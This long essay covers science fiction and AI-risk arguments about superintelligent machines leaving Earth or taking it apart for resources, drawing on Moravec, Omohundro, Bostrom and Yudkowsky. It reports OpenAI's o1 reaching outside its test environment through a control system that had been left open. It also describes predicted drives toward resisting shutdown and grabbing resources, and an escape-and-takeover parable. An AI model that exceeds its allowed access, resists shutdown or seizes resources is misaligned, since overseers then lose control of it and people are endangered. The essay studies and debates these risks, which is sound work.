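Iain M. Banks's Culture novels are about a rich civilisation in which people live alongside Minds, enormously intelligent machines that run its ships and habitats. Old civilisations in these books often Sublime, meaning they leave the physical galaxy for another kind of existence and rarely take any further interest in the one they left. In *Look to Windward* (2000), Minds always reflect the basic traits and assumptions of the society that builds them. Some societies have tried to build a "perfect AI" without any such inheritance, and each of these AIs has Sublimed at once. *Look to Windward by Iain M. Banks* (2013), a review of the novel, quotes the narrator's remark that the Culture took this as "almost a personal insult".

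If neutral machines always left as soon as they were switched on, engineers would find them useless and would add attachments until they got a machine that stayed. Every machine still around would then be biased, and bias would be a requirement rather than the defect people usually worry about. That isn't reassuring in itself, since a machine might stay because it was attached to copper or cheap electricity rather than to people. The Culture's Minds are attached to people, either by luck or because its founders chose well.

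A mind with no preferences would have no reason to Sublime or to do anything else, so a perfect AI that Sublimes must have inherited or acquired at least one, perhaps curiosity or a liking for whatever Subliming offers. Banks doesn't say where that preference comes from, and without an explanation, the rule that perfect AIs Sublime is only a fact about his fictional universe. A general argument that machines would leave has to explain why a machine without human values would still want to be elsewhere.

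The Culture's Minds could leave by Subliming, but they mostly stay. According to the fan wiki TV Tropes, the Culture is suspicious of Subliming because nearly every civilisation that did it left nobody behind, and some of the Sublimed consider the Culture immature and hedonistic for staying. The Minds also seem to enjoy their work. Glenn (2020), in *Diamond Age 75 (61)*, describes them as creating, guiding and protecting a "privileged, long-lived, thrill-seeking human population". Fetlińska (2018), in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series*, finds that they share traits with people, including strong emotions.

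*The Culture novels as a dystopia*, an essay on a discussion forum, gives a darker explanation. It argues that the Minds must have locked in the values of those present when the Culture began, and that their refusal to Sublime is a sign of stasis. That may well be right, but the people who live there have little reason to object. Moravec's Exes become dangerous by rewriting themselves. A Mind that can't outgrow its affection for people is safer to live with than one that can, even if it misses something wonderful as a result.

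*Look to Windward* also features the Chelgrians, the only species in these novels that left some of its members behind when it Sublimed. Those who Sublimed remain in touch with those who didn't. After the Culture's meddling sets off a Chelgrian civil war, the Sublimed demand a Culture death for every Chelgrian one. An agent travels to Masaq', a ring-shaped artificial world, to kill billions of its people by destroying the Mind that runs it. The Sublimed Chelgrians don't need anything from the physical galaxy, but they still have a grudge. Most arguments for safe departure assume that a being with no use for Earth's resources would have no other reason to harm it.

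### The missing destinations

Hardly any of the machines in departure stories stay in the solar system. Golem's route leads out of the known universe, Samantha moves beyond matter, and the aeais escape to another universe. The Sublimed leave physical existence, the SI has a planet that can be reached only by wormhole, and Campbell's Machine sets off for the people of another star.

Almost no stories of this kind use Venus. In Campbell's "Rebellion", exiles go there, but they are aliens sent by people. A closer fit is Rudy Rucker's *Software* (1982), where robots that have rebelled against people run their own city on the Moon, though they still have plans for human brains. The best example for the asteroid belt is probably Greg Egan's *Diaspora* (1997), where robots called gleisners live mostly off Earth and leave its surface to flesh-and-blood people. Stories in which machines settle in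 or near the Sun and leave Earth alone are rarer still. When machine civilisations do work on a large scale close to the Sun, as in *Accelerando* and *The Medusa Chronicles*, they tend to take planets apart.

Writers send the machines to another universe partly for the sake of the plot, because the story can end there. If the machines go to the asteroid belt, readers will want to know what they do next and what happens when the belt runs out. Any named place in the solar system raises similar questions, since it has neighbours and a limited supply of rock.

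So people in these stories are often safe because of where the machines go, rather than because the machines wish them well. Samantha can't shade Earth or mine it, because she no longer uses light or metal. No known computer works that way, and a real Samantha who left Theodore's city would have to run on hardware somewhere. She might be just as fond of him and still want the sunlight. Bernal, Moravec and Bardi considered only destinations that exist, and each found that competition for resources was still a problem.

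*Diaspora* shows another danger of separation, which is that people may not trust the machines even when they need their help. When a burst of radiation from colliding neutron stars threatens to destroy the biosphere, software citizens of Earth's underground computers borrow robot bodies to warn the people on the surface. They offer to upload them, which means copying their minds to run on computers. Many people refuse because they suspect a trick. The machines have kept apart from them so well that hardly anyone on the surface has a reason to trust them.

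### What people lose when the machines go

How much harm the machines do by leaving depends mainly on what they had been doing for people. In *Her* they kept people company and organised their lives, and in *Golem XIV* they gave lectures. Campbell's Machine had supplied every meal, so its departure did far more damage than that of McDonald's frightened aeais, although its intentions were better.

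The effects on money and trade would be worse than a broken heart but less severe than a famine. Kurland quotes an exchange from Robert Heinlein's *Beyond This Horizon* (1942), in which a computer runs an economy. One character asks what would happen if he took an axe to it, and a friend predicts "a series of panics and booms" that might end in war. People in that world still know how to farm, but the farmers would have trouble selling what they grew. Moravec's pensioners would be worse off, since they would lose their whole income if the companies in space stopped paying tax.

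In Heinlein's *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress* (1966), people lose a machine's company but keep its services, while in most of these stories they lose both. A computer called Mike runs the air, water, temperature, sewage and phone systems of Luna City, the main settlement on the Moon. He also becomes conscious, makes friends and helps run a revolution. After Earth bombards the Moon, Mike stops talking to anyone. The settlers have lost a friend and an ally, but they survive because the computer still does its routine jobs, including supplying their air.

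The agreement in *Pandora's Star* brings about the same separation on purpose. A superintelligence that planned to leave might provide simpler software to keep the pumps and power stations running, but people would need to be able to repair that software. If it left nothing, they would need to remember how to manage without it. Campbell's hobbyists are valuable because they have kept up skills that everyone else thought pointless.

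If machines are going to leave, it's better that they leave early, before people forget how to do the work themselves. Most farmers, engineers and doctors would still know their jobs after a year of superintelligent help, but almost nobody would after 150 years, as in "The Machine". A long record of excellent service would make people trust a machine more, but it would also make its departure more dangerous.

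### What silence means

Campbell's Machine makes a speech before it goes and Samantha says goodbye, but Annie says nothing. To an outsider, several explanations fit its silence about equally well. Annie could have broken down, lost interest in people or become too advanced to talk to them, or it could be planning something. According to Cannonball Read, Annie apparently becomes more powerful than anyone had imagined after it stops communicating, so people in the novel can at least rule out a mere breakdown.

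How worrying the silence is depends on how often harmless machines would explain themselves. Suppose half of them would and dangerous ones never would. A silent departure is then twice as likely from a dangerous machine as from a harmless one, which doubles the odds of danger. People who had put the probability of danger at 10% (odds of one to nine) should raise it to about 18% (two to nine). But if harmless machines never explain themselves either, because people no longer interest them, as Golem's theory of the gaps would predict, silence is equally likely from both kinds and people learn nothing from it.

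A farewell speech isn't much better as evidence, because a dangerous machine clever enough to follow this calculation would make one. Even an honest speech may reveal less than it seems to. Lem says on Lem.pl that while writing Golem's lecture he came to think of a brain as separable from a personality, which is why Golem regards simulating a character as a constraint on its mind. The voice that audiences hear would then be one Golem puts on so that they can understand it, and they could listen to every lecture without learning what Golem wanted.

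A machine's behavior after it leaves would be more informative, if anyone could see it. Astronomers might detect a large machine industry in the asteroid belt by its heat and could work out whether it was growing, but nobody can observe machines in another universe. Mannie, the computer technician who narrates *The Moon Is a Harsh Mistress*, knows where Mike's hardware is and can still use it, but he never finds out whether his friend is dead.

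## The view that machines will take Earth apart

In most departure stories, the machines end up somewhere that requires no rock or sunlight. A machine that stays in this universe needs both, and many people who worry about AI expect it to take some of them from Earth. Their argument is short:

1. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more matter and energy.
2. Earth has some of both.
3. A machine that doesn't care what happens on Earth has no reason to go without them, unless they cost more to get than they are worth.

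So an indifferent machine would take Earth apart if it could gain more resources than it used in doing so. It wouldn't have to be angry with people or afraid of them. In a 2008 book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you, but "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The argument would hold even if human bodies were useless to the machine, because a machine that used only the rock under a city would still destroy the city.

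### Why almost any goal needs resources

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to acquire resources and protect themselves. He calls these tendencies drives, meaning that they will appear unless designers explicitly counteract them. He expects even a chess-playing robot to copy itself onto other machines, resist anyone who tries to turn it off, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) explains why the robot would want resources. More computing power helps it play better chess, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks.

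The machine also has a reason to hurry, because if it gets resources sooner, it can use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first. A machine that starts on Earth therefore has a reason to mine Earth, where it can dig up rock long before its first factory on an asteroid produces anything.

Bostrom developed Omohundro's idea into what people now call instrumental convergence, the thesis that machines with very different final goals will pursue many of the same intermediate ones. He thought that even a machine with no rivals would not stop at the hardware it needed to run its own mind, because it could always turn spare matter into backups, defences or more computers. A single self-replicating probe would be enough to start collecting that matter. Even a machine whose goal was to make exactly 32 paperclips might use further resources to keep checking that it had made 32. Bostrom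 acknowledged that the paperclip example works only if the machine gives up nothing it cares about by using the extra resources.

*Instrumental Divergence*, a philosophy paper, challenges the thesis. It concludes that a machine with randomly picked desires has at most an even chance of choosing to acquire resources. But stored energy is useful mainly for what the machine does next, so a result like this depends heavily on whether the model lets the machine save energy now and use it later. Companies also don't pick their machines' goals at random. They want machines that can finish long and difficult projects, which generally take energy and hardware.

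### A model of indifference

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned the argument into mathematics. They divide the universe into regions. At each step, the machine assigns its resources to regions and acts in each of them, and its actions can use resources up or produce more. Its score is a sum in which each term depends only on how one region ends up:

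*U* = *U*₁ + *U*₂ + … + *U*ₙ

The machine is indifferent to Earth if Earth adds the same amount to its score whatever happens there. Its only reason to act on Earth is then to get resources for use elsewhere. Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a plan a "cheap lunch" if it replaces whatever resources it uses, as a solar panel replaces the energy that went into making it. Suppose a cheap lunch on Earth would let the machine do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, without tying up anything it needs there. They prove that every optimal plan then involves taking resources from Earth. If the machine does care about Earth, but what happens there can change Earth's part of the score by at most Δ, the same holds whenever the gain elsewhere is greater than Δ.

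They admit that the proofs will seem trivial to anyone who already finds the argument obvious. The model is still useful because it shows exactly where an opponent has to object. They cite Frank Tipler's claim that resources are so abundant that powerful machines will leave people alone. In the model, abundance elsewhere does not affect whether machines leave people alone.

Their toy example, the Bit Universe, illustrates this. Each region is a row of bits, and the machine's goal is to have as many ones as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which permanently ruins the bit but yields one unit of energy, and it can use one unit to turn a zero into a one. Suppose space contains 1,000 zeros and Earth, to which the machine is indifferent, has four bits. Without Earth, the machine has to burn 500 of the zeros in space to convert the other 500. If it burns Earth's four bits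 first, it ends up with 502 ones. The gain is only 0.4%, but the machine has no reason to forgo it, even if space contained a billion zeros.

The machine also interferes with Earth if it cares about ones there. It turns some of Earth's bits into ones and may burn others, but it leaves at most one zero. Inhabitants who liked a particular pattern of ones and zeros would lose it whether or not the machine cared about ones there. So a machine has to care about something close to what the inhabitants want, not just about Earth.

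Benson-Tilsen and Soares describe the model's limits. The machine maximises its score perfectly, knows what its actions will do, and stands outside the world it acts on. The model treats other powerful agents only as part of the environment. The machine would also spare Earth if stripping it used more resources than it yielded, but they find that condition implausible, given that each square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day. That seems right for a machine that nobody can resist, but one that people could still damage would have to account for what it might lose in a fight.

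### Seventy-seven dollars

Yudkowsky's 2024 essay on sunlight, on MIRI's website, answers a claim he attributes to effective accelerationists, who want AI development to go faster. They say that superintelligences will leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Yudkowsky replies that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods billionaire, has $170 billion, and that this doesn't mean he will give you $77.18. The sum is the share of Arnault's fortune that corresponds to Earth's share of the Sun's light:

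$170,000,000,000 × 4.54 × 10⁻¹⁰ = $77.18

A machine that surrounded the Sun with collectors would have to leave a gap for Earth to get any light other than infrared, and would lose that same tiny fraction of its energy by doing so. Yudkowsky argues that the small size of the loss isn't a reason to accept it. Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive biscuit, but whether he does depends almost entirely on whether he wants to, and very little on his having $170 billion. Giving money away at random wouldn't help either, because he would run out before he had paid for three billion things, and he could spend $77 in far more ways than that.

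Yudkowsky's comparison isn't quite fair, because it treats all the Sun's light as the machine's income from the start. Earth already gets its sunlight, so people would be asking the machine not to take something, which is usually a smaller favour than giving something. Arnault doesn't take $77 from strangers either. But this objection helps people only if the machine recognises that the sunlight is theirs. The law and presumably a conscience stop Arnault from taking the money, but neither would restrain an indifferent machine with no equals.

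The calculation also covers only sunlight. A machine that left a gap for sunlight to reach Earth might still want the planet's material, and Earth makes up half the rock in the inner solar system. If Arnault's fortune represented all that rock, asking the machine to spare Earth would be like asking him for $85 billion.

### Horses, hot dogs and land

People might be able to pay for the sunlight by trading with the machines. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, Freedonia needs 6 hours to make 10 hot dogs and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania needs 10 hours to make either batch. Each country wants 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Without trade, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes an extra 30 buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs, Freedonia works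 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

This is the law of comparative advantage, and optimists sometimes take it to mean that a superintelligence would always do better by trading with people than by getting rid of them. Yudkowsky points out that the arithmetic assumes both countries go on existing. It leaves out the resources needed to keep the weaker partner alive and the other uses the stronger partner could find for its land. Horses could still pull things after the car arrived, but people sent many of them to the glue factory because their work was worth less than their hay.

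Suppose a farmer lives on a hectare that grows just enough food for one person. In spare hours, the farmer makes parts that a machine would need 5 units of electricity a year to make itself, and trades them for goods that the machine uses 2 units to make. The machine gains 3 units a year from the trade, and the farmer gains too. But if the machine covered the hectare with solar panels, it would gain a net 50 units a year. As Ricardo's law predicts, the machine does better by trading with the farmer than by ignoring the farmer, but taking the land would gain it 47 units a year more than trading.

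A farmer would gain a lot from this if the machine had to respect the farmer's ownership of the land. The machine would offer rent, perhaps 20 units a year, and the farmer could buy food grown somewhere else. Horses never had that option because they owned nothing. People own almost everything now, so their survival would depend more on whether the machine had to pay for what it used than on how useful their labour was. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model too, a machine trades only while trading gets it more than force would.

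### Why one machine would want all the light

All this assumes that some superintelligence wants all the sunlight, when a few gigawatts might be enough. Yudkowsky gives a commercial reason to expect one that does. He argues that if OpenAI built an AI that escaped into the woods with a one-kilowatt solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would call it a failure and build another, and if it didn't, a competitor would. The most profitable AI is one that solves hard problems, such as curing cancer, and he doubts that an easygoing machine could solve them.

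Yudkowsky's evidence comes from o1, then OpenAI's latest model. In one security test, o1 had to break into a program and retrieve hidden text, but a fault in the test had kept the program from starting. The model searched the network and found a control system that the testers had left open by mistake. It used this system to start a new copy of the program with an instruction to print the text. Yudkowsky compares o1 with Stockfish, a chess program that plays to win or keep every pawn although it has no feelings about pawns. He argues that persistence comes with the ability to find winning moves, and that a version of Stockfish that willingly gave up a pawn or two would be more complicated to build.

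Both examples show machines that work hard at a task, which isn't the same as wanting an unlimited amount of anything. Stockfish tries to keep every pawn on the board but doesn't try to acquire more boards. Yudkowsky answers that a goal with built-in limits on space, time and effort is more complicated than one without them, so training that nobody fully controls will probably produce a machine with many goals, at least one of which could always be furthered with a little more energy. This prediction about how training works may be right, but the o1 incident doesn't test it.

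One could try to build a machine that satisfices, a design Herbert Simon suggested in 1956. Such a machine carries out any plan that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. Yudkowsky objects that building an ambitious machine to do the work is also a good enough plan, and might be the easiest one for a lazy machine. Benson-Tilsen and Soares raise the same difficulty but conclude only that it's unclear whether such a design would be safe. Their conclusion is better because a satisficer would have many acceptable plans, and nothing in its goal would make it choose the dangerous one.

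Even if most superintelligent machines would leave Earth alone, one is enough to take it apart if the others can't or won't stop it. Yudkowsky thinks only an international treaty against building superintelligence would prevent such a machine, because ordinary competition between companies won't make every machine easygoing.

### What the sunlight essay leaves open

Yudkowsky insists that he is refuting only one inference, that people on Earth will be safe because the solar system is so large. The essay doesn't try to prove that superintelligences will be indifferent to us. He complains that when he shows that indifferent machines wouldn't leave Earth its sunlight, people answer that the machines will love us like parents. When he argues against that, they go back to the size of the solar system.

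He also notes that a machine that did care about people wouldn't need a large solar system. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so 8 billion bodies need 800 billion watts, about 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

So the argument for dismantling still needs a reason to expect indifference. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares try to supply one in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) and in the answers to readers' questions on its website. One answer, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, includes a parable by Soares. While some engineers reassure each other that their AI will have complex values, it becomes superintelligent and escapes. It burns every human being and the rest of the biosphere for fuel, pulls the hydrogen out of the Sun to fuse it more efficiently, and sets off for other stars at nearly the speed of light. It builds galaxies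 full of puppet shows that satisfy strange drives it picked up in training. The shows are extremely complex, as the engineers said the AI's values would be, but nobody is watching them.

The parable shows that complicated values needn't include any concern for people, but it doesn't show that training will produce values this alien, or that a machine trained on human writing would have no attachment to humans at all. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is highly likely. How much a reader agrees with them depends mostly on what values the reader expects training to produce, rather than on anything about the solar system.

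### Moravec's ending

Moravec thought that machines would convert Earth even if they were fond of us. He predicted that robot companies would pay for a long human retirement, but he didn't expect it to last. In "Superhumanism", a 1995 *Wired* interview with Charles Platt, he said that the space divisions of bankrupt companies would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

The wildlife would soon turn all the nearby material into machines and use all the available sunlight. Open war would be rare, because "fighting wastes energy, and a third entity can eat the pieces". The machines would compete by packing more thought into less matter. Eventually they would form a warmly glowing region of space, surrounded by a shell of robots, that would spread towards Earth. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," Moravec said, though he expected the takeover to be "swift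 and painless".

Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, explains why the machines wouldn't simply bypass Earth. As they run out of undeveloped territory, their success depends increasingly on making better use of the matter already within reach, and a planet of mostly idle rock wastes computing capacity. He estimates that a human mind with a simulated body and surroundings would take 10¹⁸ bits, so a city of a million people would take 10²⁴ bits. If every hundred atoms stored one bit, the 10⁵⁶ atoms he counts in the solar system could hold 10³⁰ such cities.

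Moravec thought the machines would use some of this capacity to remember us. In his view, a powerful enough mind that thought hard about a person from the past would, in effect, simulate that person in full detail, and the simulated person would be as alive as anyone. By his figures, storing all 8 billion people now alive, with their surroundings, would take roughly 30 tonnes of rock, plus energy to run the simulation. The machines could therefore keep a copy of humanity and still use practically the whole planet, which is why he could expect them to treasure the world they came from and also consume it.

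But the people these machines preserved might not be us. Moravec told Platt that machines could reconstruct human society by tracing atomic events backwards in time. However, much of the evidence has left Earth as light and heat, and no machine could catch up with it. Moravec also accepted that some of the simulations would be artistic improvements on history. He even thought that the present moment was almost certainly a simulation and had probably never happened physically. People who want to survive may not be satisfied with an inaccurate copy made after they die.

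At the conference where he presented *Pigs in Cyberspace*, Moravec considered a version in which the machines ask people first. According to the discussion notes published with the essay, the machines would get all of Earth's raw material, including people's bodies, and people would get an improved simulated world to live in. He doubted that this would work for long. The simulated people would still have to compete for computing time, and the essay compares them to someone plodding along in a diving suit among acrobatic dolphins. To keep up, they would replace one part of their minds after another until nothing human was left. He thought scattered pockets of people might survive apart from the competition. Others at the session asked whether practically immortal machines would keep competing or might become addicted to pleasures of their own making and stop bothering anybody.

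### Who would accept being replaced

Moravec denied that any of this would be a demise. He told Platt that the robots would be "a continuation of us", and no more our extinction than a new generation of children is the extinction of their parents. He added that robots were much more likely to resurrect us than our biological children are. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said Moravec's book *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*. Moravec's comparison of robots to children has an important flaw, because children normally let their parents live out their lives.

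The website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes two other people who seem willing to accept AIs replacing humans. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training an AI by rewarding success), has asked whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all. Humans replaced earlier species, he said, and it is arrogant to think our form should last for ever. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, reportedly told Elon Musk that different kinds of intelligence would one day compete for resources and the best would win. When Musk objected that the machines would destroy humanity, Page called him a "specieist".

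Sutton is right that nothing guarantees our species a permanent place, but that isn't a reason to give our place up to whatever comes next. Page's view has a different weakness, since the winner of a competition for resources, such as Soares's puppeteer, is best at getting resources but may be worse in every other respect.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't object to succession in principle. They want humanity to build superintelligence one day, and they say they care about minds that run on transistors as well as human ones. They fear that a machine built in a hurry may not be conscious, and that even a conscious one probably wouldn't want a universe full of other flourishing minds. They compare this to the paradox of tolerance, since someone who wants a future with many strange civilisations can't hand all the power to a mind that would allow only one.

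The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, with its fear, pain and early deaths, from the state of being extinct, with no more people, art or science. On what Torres calls equivalence views, only the process can be bad. If a machine persuaded everybody to stop having children and the last people died of old age, nothing bad would have happened, whereas a massacre would be about as bad as anything could be. Torres broadly agrees, but doubts that superintelligence is likely to kill us. On further-loss views, the end of humanity is an additional loss, possibly far greater than the deaths.

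Moravec's promise of a painless takeover addresses the suffering, but the takeover would still cut billions of lives short, which both kinds of view can count as a great harm. He addresses the further loss by claiming that the robots continue humanity. Whether that claim succeeds depends partly on the definition of "humanity", which some philosophers use for any intelligent life that began on Earth. On that definition, humanity would survive even if every human being died. Torres points out that people who agree that we must prevent human extinction may therefore want quite different things.

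A few people think it would be better if humanity no longer existed, though most of them reject killing to bring this about. Some argue on environmental grounds that other species would recover if we were gone. They could welcome a machine that talked people out of having children and then left the planet alone, but they should be as opposed as anyone to one that took Earth apart, because it would destroy the forests and the whales too.

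## Stories in which the planets are dismantled

Yudkowsky's argument needs only a machine that doesn't care what happens on Earth. Such machines are rare in fiction, perhaps because the other characters would have nobody to argue with. When fictional machines take planets apart, they are usually trying to supply people with goods, keep up with rivals or make people happy. A measure that would stop a machine with one of these motives might not stop a machine with another.

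### Factories with no reason to stop

Philip K. Dick's story "Autofac" appeared in the magazine *Galaxy* in November 1955. History of Information's *One of the First Fictional Depictions of Autonomous Machine Self-Replication* suggests that the mathematician John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing automata may have influenced it. The story begins five years after a world war ruined every civilisation on Earth. During the war, people set up a network of automatic factories that decided for themselves which food and goods to make. The factories still deliver everything the scattered survivors need, and they keep expanding and using up more raw material.

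The survivors want to run their own industry again, but they can't because the factories take the ore and will keep running as long as people need supplies. Three men smash a delivery, and the factory replaces it. They then complain that the milk is "thoroughly pizzled", a made-up word. The factory can't classify the complaint, so it sends a machine that can talk. The machine collects information and answers questions, but nobody can persuade it to shut the network down.

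Next they leave tungsten where the collecting machines of neighbouring factories will fight over it. The factories go to war, and the one in Kansas City seems to be destroyed. But the men discover that it is still working deep underground, where it has begun to make "miniature replicas of the factory itself", according to The World Dick Made's *Autofac*. It shoots these out as metal seeds, which start to build new factories wherever they land. One of the men wonders whether some seeds are travelling fast enough to leave Earth.

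In "Autofac", rivalry between the factories deprives people of their deliveries but leaves the factory able to reproduce. This counts against the hope, sometimes held by optimists, that rival machines would keep one another in check. The men think they have won because they haven't looked under the floor. They were also treating the wrong cause, since the factories compete for tungsten only to meet their quotas and would have kept digging without rivals. The designers could have prevented the whole problem with a limit on total material or a switch that people controlled, but only before the war, when either would have been easy to add.

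### Competitors who can't afford to stop

In Charles Stross's *Accelerando* (2005), planets are dismantled without anyone giving the order. The novel follows three generations of one family while software, companies and uploads trade faster and faster, until ordinary people can no longer take part in the economy. To compete in the new system, Economics 2.0, they would have to alter their minds so much that they would hardly be human. The beings that do compete descend partly from corporate software, and the family calls them the Vile Offspring.

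The Offspring take the inner planets apart to make computronium, matter arranged to compute as efficiently as possible. Call to Reason's *A Book*, a review of the novel, says they do this to meet an ever-growing demand for processing power. They are building a Matrioshka brain, a set of Dyson swarms nested like Russian dolls, with each layer running on the waste heat of the one inside it. Some of the demand comes from business that is useful only to the competitors, such as the lawsuits that, according to the same review, companies file against one another every sixteen seconds.

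Utopia or Dystopia's *Accelerando II* complains that Stross never questions whether so much computing is worth having. It compares this to the Soviet Union making more and more steel without asking what it was for. That is a fair criticism of anyone who looks forward to a Matrioshka brain, but competition explains why the Offspring build one anyway. Each of them needs more capacity because the others are getting more, so the total can grow enormously without serving any purpose. A trader that decided it had enough would fall behind, and its rivals would use the rock instead.

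The people who keep human minds move outwards, and many settle in cities that float in Saturn's atmosphere. Saturn suits them because its gravity is about the same as Earth's, as Stephen Baxter mentions in Lightspeed's *Stephen Baxter* (2016), an interview about a different novel. They can see that Saturn will be dismantled too, and they hold an election partly about whether to flee. The Offspring keep sending them reconstructed copies of dead people, who arrive with a list of frequently asked questions. This is close to the resurrection Moravec promised, except that the settlers, not the machines, have to house the resurrected.

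An essay on the novel, *Accelerando as a "Slow, Reasonably Nice Takeoff" Story*, recommends it to people who expect defensive technology and a balance of power to keep a fairly normal economy going. The essay calls such a world unlikely but worth describing in detail, and credits Stross with more or less doing so. "Reasonably nice" is about right, since humans survive the loss of Earth. But they survive on whatever the competitors haven't yet used, and a balance of power among the competitors gives none of them a reason to leave Saturn alone.

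### When the machines are people

*Ra*, by the British writer qntm, begins as a story about magic, which scientists discovered in the 1970s and students now learn as a branch of engineering. It first ran as an online serial, mostly between 2011 and 2014, according to Author Wars' *Ra*. The magic turns out to draw on Ra, a machine that controls the power of the Sun. Long before the story begins, people who lived as uploads fought people who still had bodies, and used the machine to dismantle the planets for computing. The survivors then gained control of the machine and rebuilt an Earth.

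The uploads' case is stronger than it sounds. On Moravec's estimates, a person with a simulated body and surroundings would need about 4 milligrams of rock. If the 8 billion people now alive divided Earth equally, each would get 750 billion tonnes, which could hold about 200 billion billion uploads. If the uploads think that more happy lives are always better, and that a life in a computer counts for as much as any other, they might conclude that each person with a body is preventing that many others from existing.

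They could reach this conclusion without cruelty or alien values, and each of them might remember a human childhood. Human values have often allowed people to take land from others who seemed to be wasting it, yet much of the worry about AI assumes that people would be safe if machines had human values. One weakness in the uploads' argument is that taking a planet can wrong the people who already live there, while failing to create new people wrongs nobody. The same argument would also justify taking the uploads' own matter once somebody found a way to fit a mind into two milligrams.

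### Five centuries' notice

*The Medusa Chronicles* is a sequel to Arthur C. Clarke's 1971 novella "A Meeting with Medusa". Its hero, Howard Falcon, is half machine after an accident and lives for centuries. Early in the novel, his government sends him to find out why robots that mine ice in the outer solar system have stopped responding. An accident has destroyed several of them, and the rest appear to be in mourning. According to Reactor's *An Ambassador Between Man and Machine* (2016), Falcon's superiors tell him to speak a phrase that will wipe the robots' minds and get the ice moving again, but he refuses.

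People later send such machines to Jupiter to collect helium-3, a fusion fuel that is very scarce on Earth. The machines can stand the conditions there, but, as Baxter told Lightspeed, "they start pursuing their own agenda". Eventually they issue the Jupiter Ultimatum, which Di Filippo (2016), in *Paul Di Filippo reviews Stephen Baxter & Alastair Reynolds*, describes as concerning the fate of Earth five centuries later. When the five centuries are up, the machines take Earth.

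Baxter also explained that mining in space was appealing because Earth could become "a kind of park" while people fetched what they needed from elsewhere. Moravec's plan for the robot companies had much the same appeal. In the novel, the arrangement works for a time, but it also puts the machines in charge of industry across the solar system while people keep Earth. By the time the machines and people come into conflict, the machines no longer need anything that people make.

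The machines in *The Medusa Chronicles* (Baxter and Reynolds, 2016) want Mercury, where people have a large settlement. In an extract from the novel, the settlers attack first. Their mass drivers, electromagnetic rails that normally throw ore into space, hurl up screens of rock and dust, and the machines' ships fly straight into them. This disables about a tenth of the fleet within seconds. The remaining ships regroup and destroy the ice mines, the mass drivers and the solar farms. They leave the settlements intact, but people in a sealed town on Mercury can't live for long without water and power. Readers on The StoryGraph report that the machines later build a huge structure there to collect the Sun's energy and turn Jupiter's surface into a weapon.

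The machines are "not so much evil as they are incredibly patient", says Barnes & Noble's *The Medusa Chronicles Is Thoughtful Sci-Fi That Transcends Nostalgia*, and they see people only in terms of how people use resources. Of the minds in these stories, they are the closest to the indifferent machine in Yudkowsky's argument. An indifferent machine would give people notice only if it gained by doing so. It might gain, because people with somewhere to go are less likely to fight to the death, and a machine that already had Jupiter, which has 318 times Earth's mass, would lose little by waiting. But the machines once called Falcon "Father", so they may have kept some regard for people. Their behaviour fits either explanation, which is a problem for Falcon because only regard would protect people who could no longer fight back.

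The 500 years' notice would make evacuation much easier in any case. If births and deaths balanced, moving 8 billion people in that time would require 16 million to leave each year, or about 44,000 a day. But if people had fewer children and the population shrank by 1% a year, only about 50 million would be left to evacuate at the end. This calculation wouldn't hold if people lived much longer, and medicine in the novel can extend lives enormously, so many of those who hear the ultimatum might still be living on Earth when it expires.

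The five-hundred-year warning lets humanity survive, but it also leaves time for resentment to grow, and people are not reconciled to losing Earth. After Earth falls, they are scattered across the solar system, and a faction that wants revenge recruits Falcon as its go-between.

### Friendship and ponies

In "Friendship is Optimal", a 2012 story by a writer who goes by Iceman, the machine cares about people a great deal. A toy company commissions an online game based on the television series *My Little Pony*, and a leading AI expert called Hanna builds an artificial Princess Celestia to run it. According to TV Tropes, Celestia's one basic drive is "to satisfy everybody's values through friendship and ponies". She needs a person's consent before uploading them to live in the game as a pony.

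Celestia keeps to the rule and is very good at getting consent. She knows what each person wants and can arrange their circumstances so that moving looks better and better. Getting consent also becomes easier as more people leave, because those who remain have fewer friends and jobs to stay for. The last have none, so they may agree to something they would have turned down if everyone had decided at once. Once almost everybody is inside, Celestia turns Earth into computers to run the game. She then spreads to other stars and uses up alien species that don't fit the definition of a human being that Hanna gave her.

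Her residents really are happy. The story is disturbing because her concern for people gives her a reason to take Earth apart, since more matter lets her run more and longer lives. A machine that wanted only to keep people company might have made do with a few data centres. The consent rule doesn't protect the planet or its animals, because it covers only what she does to human minds.

Dick's factories and Celestia both go wrong in serving people, but Celestia is more intelligent. She would know at once why somebody was complaining about the milk, even if the complaint used the made-up word that confuses the factory. Her intelligence also makes her harder to stop, because she can persuade anyone who might have objected. Hanna's mistake was to write down only a small part of what people value and have a very capable machine maximise it, so making the machine cleverer or more devoted would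 only make matters worse.

### Bloom and the case without a mind

In Wil McCarthy's novel *Bloom* (1998), the dismantling is done not by a superintelligence but by mycora, self-replicating machines smaller than bacteria. Shalizi explains in *The Mildew That Ate New Guinea* that they escaped control in the highlands of New Guinea and turned Earth's living matter, including most of humanity, into more mycora. They then became able to consume inorganic materials too. Sunlight and the solar wind carried their spores from planet to planet, and about twenty years later they had colonised everything within the orbit of Mars.

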